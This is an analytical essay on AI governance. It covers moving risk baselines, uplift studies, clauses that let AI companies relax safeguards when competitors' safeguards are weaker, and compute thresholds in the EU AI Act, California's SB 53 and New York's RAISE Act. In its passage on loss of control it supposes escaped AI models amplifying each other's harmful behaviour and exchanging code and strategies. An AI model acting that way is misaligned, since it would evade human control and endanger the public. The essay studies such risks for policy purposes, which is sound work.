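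Anthropic's regular risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, as well as marginal risk. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is relatively small. If a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The baseline can still move, but these rules make it harder for the company to rely on that without its overseers noticing.

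### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also involves comparing models. Williams and colleagues think it allows developers to consider open models when deciding how well to secure their own. They find it less clear whether developers may consider competitors' models when deciding on safety measures, such as those that prevent misuse.

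The Code's phrase "similarly safe or safer" refers to another model's safety, not just its capabilities. A new model that matches an old one in capability but has weaker protections would be less safe, so it shouldn't qualify. But the word "similarly" allows some decline, so a chain of models, each similar to the last, could gradually become less safe, as chains of medical devices can.

A rule-writer who borrows the phrase could limit the drift by requiring every reference model to have had its own full risk assessment. Then no model could qualify merely by resembling another that qualified the same way. The assessments would also have to judge absolute risk or use a fixed baseline, because a moving baseline would let the drift continue through them.

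### Open-weight models as the baseline

The best open-weight model is often the most natural moving baseline, because its developer can't withdraw it. But testers can easily set this baseline too low or too high.

Testing the open-weight model only as its developer released it, with its refusals intact, will set the baseline too low. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing the most a capable actor could get out of the weights. In the earlier example, the released version might refuse many requests and raise the success rate only to 20%, compared with 42% after someone removes the refusals. Compared with the released version, the new model would seem to add 30 percentage points instead of 8.

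The baseline may be too high if the attackers in question can't run the model. The largest open-weight models require substantial computing power and technical skill to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for less skilled users. Testers therefore need to check which models, including modified versions, novices can obtain and use.

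When a new model is open-weight, developers may want to compare it with the best closed models, but comparing only capability can badly understate the added risk. Suppose novices succeed 60% of the time with a closed model whose safeguards are off, but only 15% of the time with the public version. An open-weight model that brings them to 50% looks less dangerous than the closed one, yet it adds 35 percentage points for an attacker who can't get past the closed model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

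Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, to support both the view that the benefits of releasing weights openly may outweigh the additional risk and their warning about successive releases. They suggest that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release, which a moving baseline alone would never prompt them to do.

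A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The added risk of publishing the weights at that last stage is the difference in risk between an open model and one that people can already use through a service. Comparing publication with not offering the model at all would instead measure the combined risk of offering the model and publishing its weights, and would probably make the benefits of publication look larger too.

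### Testing against a world that no longer exists

Researchers often measure a model's added risk with an uplift study. They randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the model and see which does better at a task. The baseline is whatever the control group is allowed to use. Many studies allow internet search, which used to be a good approximation of a world without AI.

Developers have measured added risk in different ways. In 2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, so its method would detect the accumulated effect of several years of AI progress. It assumed attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. OpenAI's comparison, which involved no human participants, measured gpt-oss against existing open-weight models, so it could detect only what gpt-oss added to other recent models.

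A control group without modern AI is becoming hard to assemble. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so researchers have to block them. Many volunteers have already learned things from AI models, and some will use one during the study even if the rules forbid it. In the earlier example, if a fifth of the search-only group secretly used the open-weight model, that group's success rate would rise from 8% to about 15%, and the new model's measured effect would fall from 42 percentage points to about 35.

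The study can also exaggerate the model's effect. People who have become used to AI may be worse at searching and reading technical papers than similar people were in 2021. The control group would then do worse than people did in 2021.

A baseline frozen at the models of 2023 is also hard to measure. The best models of that year were closed, and testers lose access to a closed model when its provider retires it. Open-weight models from 2023 are still available, but they were weaker. Even with the original model, testers may get better results than anyone could in 2023, because they now have better prompts and better software for running models as agents. A rule that uses this baseline should therefore specify the software as well as the models, and require developers to keep retired models available to testers.

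Researchers could instead measure the baseline once and reuse the results. This avoids the search for people without AI experience, but later studies have to use the same tasks and recruit similar participants. If the tasks leak onto the internet, new models may do well because the answers were in their training data.

Another option is to estimate the baseline from historical records, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same idea to scenarios such as phishing, data theft and ransomware attacks on small companies. Its baseline assumes attackers make no significant use of AI. Researchers estimate the factors that determine the risk, using a public catalogue of attack techniques and a statistical model that links the probabilities of different events. They then estimate how much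 the risk rises if all attackers in the scenario make full use of AI.

This approach needs no control group, and it produces an estimate of risk instead of a success rate on a test. It should work best for common crimes such as ransomware, which have many past cases. Biological attacks are much rarer, so those estimates depend more on expert judgment. Recent records are less useful for a pre-AI baseline, since some attackers had help from AI. Researchers would do best to collect the older records now and leave cases from after the baseline date out of later updates.

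### Using both baselines

Testers can use both baselines in one study, just as a drug trial can compare a new drug with both an existing drug and a placebo. An uplift study could give one group internet search, another the best open-weight model and a third the new model. In the earlier example, the three groups would succeed 8%, 42% and 50% of the time. The new model would therefore add 8 percentage points to what attackers can already do, and AI would have added 42 percentage points in total.

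The 8-point increase should inform whether the developer withholds the model, while the 42-point increase should inform how strong the safeguards on all such models are and how much governments spend on other defences. If a rule lets developers report only one increase, they will have a reason to choose the more flattering one, usually the smaller.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use, be more transparent about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because no developer controls the total. A regulator could set a limit on the increase in risk since a fixed date and commit in advance to reviewing all available models together when test results exceed it. The regulator would then have to act on the total risk even if every developer could show that its own model had added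 very little.

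## Writing clauses that depend on competitors' safeguards

A regulator can act on the total risk from all models, but a company controls only its own models. Several developers have therefore reserved the right to relax their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The argument for relaxing safeguards in AI is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can easily use another. The wording of the clause determines how far a company can take that argument.

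### How six companies word the comparison

The table gives the clauses that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its own.

| Company and version | Compared with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer whose model has High or Critical capability but lacks comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | The recommended security level |
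| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that passes a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| Meta, February 2025 | Anything else that could enable the threat scenario | Whether the model counts as "critical" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
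| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a threshold |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has such a model without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust its own safeguards only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
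- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- shares information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so a change that led to more small frauds could satisfy it. The clause also covers Critical capabilities, for which the framework otherwise requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could arguably use a competitor's example to specify weaker safeguards and resume sooner.

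Google DeepMind has narrowed its clause. In February 2025, it wrote that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still argues that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It may also lower the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

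Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they rate the model. If a model gets a low rating because similar help is already available, the company never has to require the stronger safeguards, so it has no reduction to announce. This makes their clauses harder for outsiders to check than OpenAI's. A rule-writer can avoid this problem by having testers rate a model's capability without considering competitors, and allowing the comparison only in a separate, recorded decision about safeguards.

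One company's clause can also affect another's. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its "critical" threshold. Williams and colleagues note that this may lead Meta to release models with lighter safeguards, which other companies could then cite as a reason to lower their own.

Anthropic's clause became much broader between 2023 and 2024. The original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. This could happen, for example, if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.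 The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

### What a company has to establish first

Before lowering its safeguards on these grounds, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is that capable, that it is less protected, and that the change would not meaningfully increase total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the companies' frameworks do not explain how they would establish any of this.

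Judging how capable a competitor's model is is difficult because companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a competitor's model may have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

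Judging the competitor's safeguards is no easier. Developers keep some of them secret, and a tester who sees only a model's answers may not notice monitoring or measures taken before release. Two developers can also get equally good protection from different techniques. A company that overestimates a competitor's capability or underestimates the competitor's safeguards may lower its own safeguards without good reason. Williams and colleagues warn that bias and competitive pressure make such mistakes more likely.

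These uncertainties compound. If a company has a 90% chance of being right about each of the three questions, and its errors are independent, it has only a 73% chance of being right about all three.

### Which risks stay the same

Even with perfect information about a competitor, total risk may rise when a company lowers its safeguards. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which it would stay the same if the two models are equally capable:

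- Attackers know that the competitor's model can help them.
- They can switch to it with little difficulty.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, but only 30 know about a poorly protected model and can run it. A company with a much better-known product then lowers its safeguards to the same level, and 80 of the 100 can now get help. The company could correctly say that the other model was already available, but it has still made help available to 50 more people.

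Using two models together can help an attacker because they may have different strengths. For instance, one may be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

Accidents need a different analysis because the people harmed don't seek out the most dangerous model. A person in a mental health crisis uses whichever chatbot they already have. Suppose a model with weak protections causes one serious incident a year per million users, and a model with strong protections causes 0.2. A competitor has 10 million users and weak protections, while the company has 100 million users and strong protections. Together, the two models cause 30 incidents a year. If the company lowers its protections to the competitor's level, the total rises to 110.

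A second poorly controlled model could double the risk of loss of control. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, so the combined risk could exceed the sum of the separate risks. A developer therefore has little reason to release a poorly controlled model just because another one already exists.

Lowering safeguards may also expose a company to lawsuits. A company that once took precautions against a risk will find it hard to argue later that the risk was unforeseeable.

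### Staying just above the weakest competitor

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the limit it sets depends on the weakest competitor. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, with safeguards that score 10, 8 and 3. Each has promised that if it lowers its safeguards, it will stay at least 1 point above the weakest competitor. The table shows the lowest scores the promise allows as the market changes.

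| Event | Company A | Company B | Company C | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 3 | None |
| A and B use their clauses | 4 | 4 | 3 | None |
| A newcomer enters with a score of 1 and all three respond | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The newcomer withdraws its model | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

The average score of the original three falls from 7 to 2 without any of them breaking a promise. Most of the fall happens before the newcomer arrives, because C is already weak enough to release A and B from their higher standards. The newcomer then lets C go lower too.

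The promise to stay above the weakest competitor prevents one kind of decline, in which companies undercut each other in turn. Anthropic's 2024 clause lacked this condition and required only that the added risk be small. If the weakest competitor's safeguards scored 3 and "small" allowed each company to go 1 point below the weakest, A could fall to 2, then B to 1 and then C to 0, even if no new company entered the market.

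The last row of the table shows a separate problem. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards when the weaker competitor improves or leaves the market. A rule-writer could add that requirement, along with a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 7, A and B could not have gone below 7, and C would have had to improve before releasing its model.

These figures are for the case where every company uses the clause fully. A company might not, because strong safeguards can attract customers and staff. OpenAI's other conditions might also prevent some of the reductions.

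### Anthropic's collective-action argument

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its clause with a new approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reasoning, which has several steps:

1. The overall risk of an AI catastrophe depends on many developers, and society should care about that overall risk.
2. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures, others could continue training and releasing models without strong protections.
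3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
5. The pause could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it promotes but "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. One recommendation is security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights.

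The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the later ones depend on the careful developer having enough influence to make up for the risk it adds by continuing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this influence might work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that such influence is strongest for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

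Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this incentive could have given outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

### Why one developer's share can be so small

The example with three developers mentioned earlier, from a comment on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS*, helps to test the collective-action argument. Each developer has an 80% chance of building a dangerous system, and 90% of such outcomes are catastrophic. The chance that all three fail to build one is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the total risk is:

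0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%

With two developers, it is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4%

The table shows how much risk each developer adds if they enter one at a time.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total risk | Risk added by the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Once all three are active, each can truthfully claim that leaving would lower the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. Those three reductions add up to 8.64 points, yet the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three left. No single developer can remove the remaining risk, because another would probably build the system anyway.

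Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. Suppose a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

The calculation assumes that:

- the developers succeed or fail independently
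- the first dangerous system settles the outcome, so later ones add no risk
- all three developers are equally likely to succeed and equally careful
- one developer's departure does not change what the others do.

The result depends on these assumptions. If each developer had only a 1% chance of success, the total risk would be about 2.67% and each developer would add 0.88 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. A developer's share is tiny only when someone else is very likely to succeed. If every dangerous system had its own independent 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 97.8% and one developer would add 5.6 points. If the three developers always succeeded or failed together, one developer's departure would not change the total risk.

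Anthropic's argument depends on some developers being more careful than others. Suppose one of three developers could reduce the chance that its system is catastrophic from 90% to 50%, and all three are equally likely to finish first. The total risk is about 76% if that developer stays and 86.4% if it leaves, so staying lowers the risk by about 10 points, before counting any influence on the others.

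The argument can be correct, but it sets a very low standard. In this model, the careful developer lowers the total risk by staying in the race as long as its own system has less than about an 81% chance of being catastrophic. An agreement that made all three developers as careful as the most careful one would reduce the total to 49.6%, and an agreement not to build such systems would reduce it to zero. The calculation supports staying only if such agreements can't be achieved, so a company that relies on it should also have to show what it has done to help achieve one.

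### Anthropic's three competitor scenarios

In December, Anthropic's policy page still listed *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as current (Anthropic, 2026). The policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
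| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

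The commitments to match competitors can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads can raise them too, but it can also allow a delay to end before the safety problem is solved. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead and holds back a model because it can't show that the risk is contained. If a competitor is about to catch up eight months later, the policy would allow Anthropic to release the model, even though neither the model nor its safeguards have changed.

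The commitment to match competitors' overall protection is also fragile, because it applies only if every relevant competitor has a strong safety argument. If three have one and a fourth does not, this commitment no longer requires Anthropic to match the three. A single newcomer without a strong safety argument could therefore end a delay in this scenario too. The commitment about individual safety measures avoids this problem because one better competitor is enough to trigger it, even if others are worse, but Anthropic promises only to make an effort.

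None of the three requires a delay in a close race that includes one careless developer. That may be the most likely situation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The two commitments that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company determined in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models, and was still evaluating the implications.

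### What happens when the evidence is missing

Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund point out that it now starts from a lower level and promises more only if other companies do more or if it has a clear lead. Both approaches depend on what competitors do, but they give different results when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

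Because competitors' safeguards are hard to assess, a clause's default may matter more than its exceptions. Suppose Anthropic can't tell whether a competitor's safeguards are strong. Under the 2025 policy, it would have had no grounds for using the escape clause, so the stronger safeguards would have stayed in force. Under the current policy, it lacks the strong evidence that would require it to match those safeguards, so the weaker commitment stays in force. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

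In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These protections include automated filters at least as robust as the first version it used, restrictions on who can get exemptions from the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Competitors' behaviour can still affect how much Anthropic adds to these protections.

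### Approval and disclosure

Anthropic has extra duties when it relies on competitors' risks to justify its own. If it determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small added contribution, its risk report must cover:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
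- the benefits of keeping its existing models or developing more advanced ones
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the comparison plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

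That phrase leaves some room to avoid the extra approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who would otherwise make the final decision may also decide whether the comparison was important enough to involve the board. Relying on competitors' risks also doesn't automatically require outside review, which is mandatory only for a heavily redacted report on highly capable models, although the Trust can request a review at any time. A stricter rule would require board approval and outside review whenever a company would have reached a different decision without the comparison.

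OpenAI's clause requires more public disclosure but less oversight. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment to its safeguards and to support its claim that it is more protective than the competitor. The clause does not require special approval from the board.

### Critics and defenders of version 3

Critics objected most to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

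In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the new policy sets no conditions Anthropic must meet before releasing a model, and that the company firmly commits to safety only when it is in the lead. Even so, thezvi considers it more honest to withdraw a commitment openly than to break it silently.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have corrected that belief, and report that some people have lost trust in its commitments as a result.

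Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could use its escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

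One concern is that a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies a release would get less attention. Another is that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic could also have promised more regardless of what competitors do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

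Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly does this by outlining legislation for frontier developers that includes risk assessments, testing and audits. Such a law could support the kind of agreement that the three-developer example lacks.

The defenders are right that an openly conditional policy is better than an unconditional one that a company will abandon under pressure, but that does not justify the particular conditions Anthropic chose. It could have kept strong safeguards as the default and required board approval, public reasons and an end date for each exception.

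### Whether companies have used these clauses

It is unclear whether any company has lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, but if a company gave a model a low rating because of what competitors offer, outsiders might not be able to tell.

Anthropic's policy change had a similar effect to using an escape clause. The company cited competition and dropped stronger future commitments while keeping its existing protections, but it did not have to show that a particular competitor had crossed a threshold with weaker safeguards. A strict clause therefore offers little protection if a company can rewrite the whole policy more easily than it can meet the clause's conditions. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

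A company needs such a clause less while it considers the absolute risk from its models low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July, including the risk from automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The clauses will matter more if such reports begin to describe high risks.

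Companies can also raise their standards without waiting for competitors. Since version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026), the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He described the delay as proactive and very substantial in such a close race. The delay suggests that a leading developer can tolerate at least a short delay on its own, though it doesn't show that it could tolerate a long one.

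### Drafting a narrower clause

A rule-writer who wants to allow for competitors' weaker safeguards can limit the exception to cases where the argument for it is strong. A company could be allowed to relax a safeguard against a specific kind of misuse only if:

- an outside tester has used the same tests on both models and found the competitor's at least as capable and less protected
- the attackers whom the safeguard is meant to stop can already obtain and use the competitor's model
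- the relaxed safeguard stays above both the competitor's and a fixed minimum
- the board approves the change and the company publishes its reasons beforehand
- the exception ends on a set date, or earlier if the competitor improves or withdraws its model.

The exception should not cover accidents or loss of control, because another company's poor safeguards do not make those risks disappear.

Outside testing would take time, and competitors might refuse access to their closed models. In either case, a company would have to keep its stronger safeguards even though they might be achieving little. That seems acceptable for catastrophic risks, and it gives companies that want an exception a reason to support shared testing. Testers can examine a competitor's open-weight model without permission, but the exception's set end date is especially important there, because otherwise a single release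 could justify the exception forever.

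## Deciding which AI models a rule covers

A rule can require safeguards, or excuse a company from them, only for the models it covers. A relative threshold covers only models near the current best, while a fixed threshold covers every model above a stated level.

### How a model drops out of a relative test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad range of tests. It compares this with the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covers a model if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

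Suppose a company releases model A in January 2026 and a competitor releases a slightly better model, B, that April. The Forum's definition covers A until April 2027, when B has been in wide use for a year. After that, the definition no longer covers A, even though A is as capable as before and may have many more users than at its release.

The two definitions usually cover the same models, but they differ if progress stalls. Suppose the best models stay at the same level for two years and a new developer then catches up with them. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s definition covers the new developer's model because it isn't behind the others, but the Forum's definition doesn't because the model only equals them. A rule that uses the words "matches or outperforms" would cover such models.

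General tests can also miss a specialised danger. A model might be two years behind in most subjects but lead in virology. The Forum's definition allows for this by counting assessments of high-risk capabilities alongside ordinary performance tests.

### Why laws count training compute

Developers can't easily tell in advance how a planned model will compare with others, so most laws define the models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

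A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the research institute Epoch AI lists. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California and New York's threshold of 10²⁶.

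Any such threshold is a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. Compute has become a worse proxy as developers have found other ways to improve models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime with a compute threshold counts training compute, and none attaches duties to the compute used to run a model. Yet a model often gives better answers if it can work on a problem for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training*, list this as one of four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

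### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses both kinds of test. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model with "high-impact capabilities". *Article 3* defines these capabilities with a relative test, under which a model must be able to do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

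Developers may argue against the presumption, but they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will, according to the summary on the Commission's *Article 52* page. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a new model with similar compute and capabilities could argue that it is now far from the most advanced. If the Commission agreed, the model could be exempt under the relative definition despite exceeding the fixed threshold.

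Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. But more efficient hardware lets more developers cross it, so there is also a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading developers.

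Two studies for the Commission suggest ways to apply these provisions. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against using compute to track a particular level of capability, because that gets harder as algorithms improve.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would measure capability directly. They combine scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming using principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few. A model has high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches that of a reference model (they use GPT-4o as an example). Evaluators can skip the remaining tests for a model that does badly on individual ones.

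They recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the models every six months. The choice of reference model largely determines what the law covers. If the Commission kept GPT-4o as the reference, the test would cover more models every year. If it switched to the newest leading model at each update, older models would no longer be covered.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

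### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from the first stage of training to a later one.

Any developer of a covered model must publish basic information when it releases a new one. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer below that threshold would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

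SB 53 sets a fixed threshold but requires regular reviews of it relative to the most capable models. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier", though only the Legislature can make the change. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

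In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick sees the review as a response to "scope creep", the growing number of developers that a fixed threshold would cover. On that reading, the threshold would mostly go up. If the Legislature raised it to 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be a frontier model under the law.

In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The law doesn't count the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public source isn't a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exception by pointing to what a competitor's model already reveals.

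New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same tests. The original version also required training compute to have cost more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), but the final version follows California's definition of a covered model. For large developers, a revenue test replaced the compute test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), with the threshold set at $500 million (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

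### How many models each test would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass fixed and relative compute thresholds up to 2028. Their method has four steps:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year and a forecast of chip supply suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of 4.1.
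2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received about 90% of it.
4. They assumed that the largest model would use roughly 5% to 50% of the year's training compute, then drew models at random until they had used up the total. They ran this simulation 1,000 times.

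The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | All models above 10²⁵ by year's end | All models above 10²⁶ by year's end | That year's models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

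The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the last column includes only new models. But even among new models, the number above 10²⁵ grows from roughly 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier stays at about 15.

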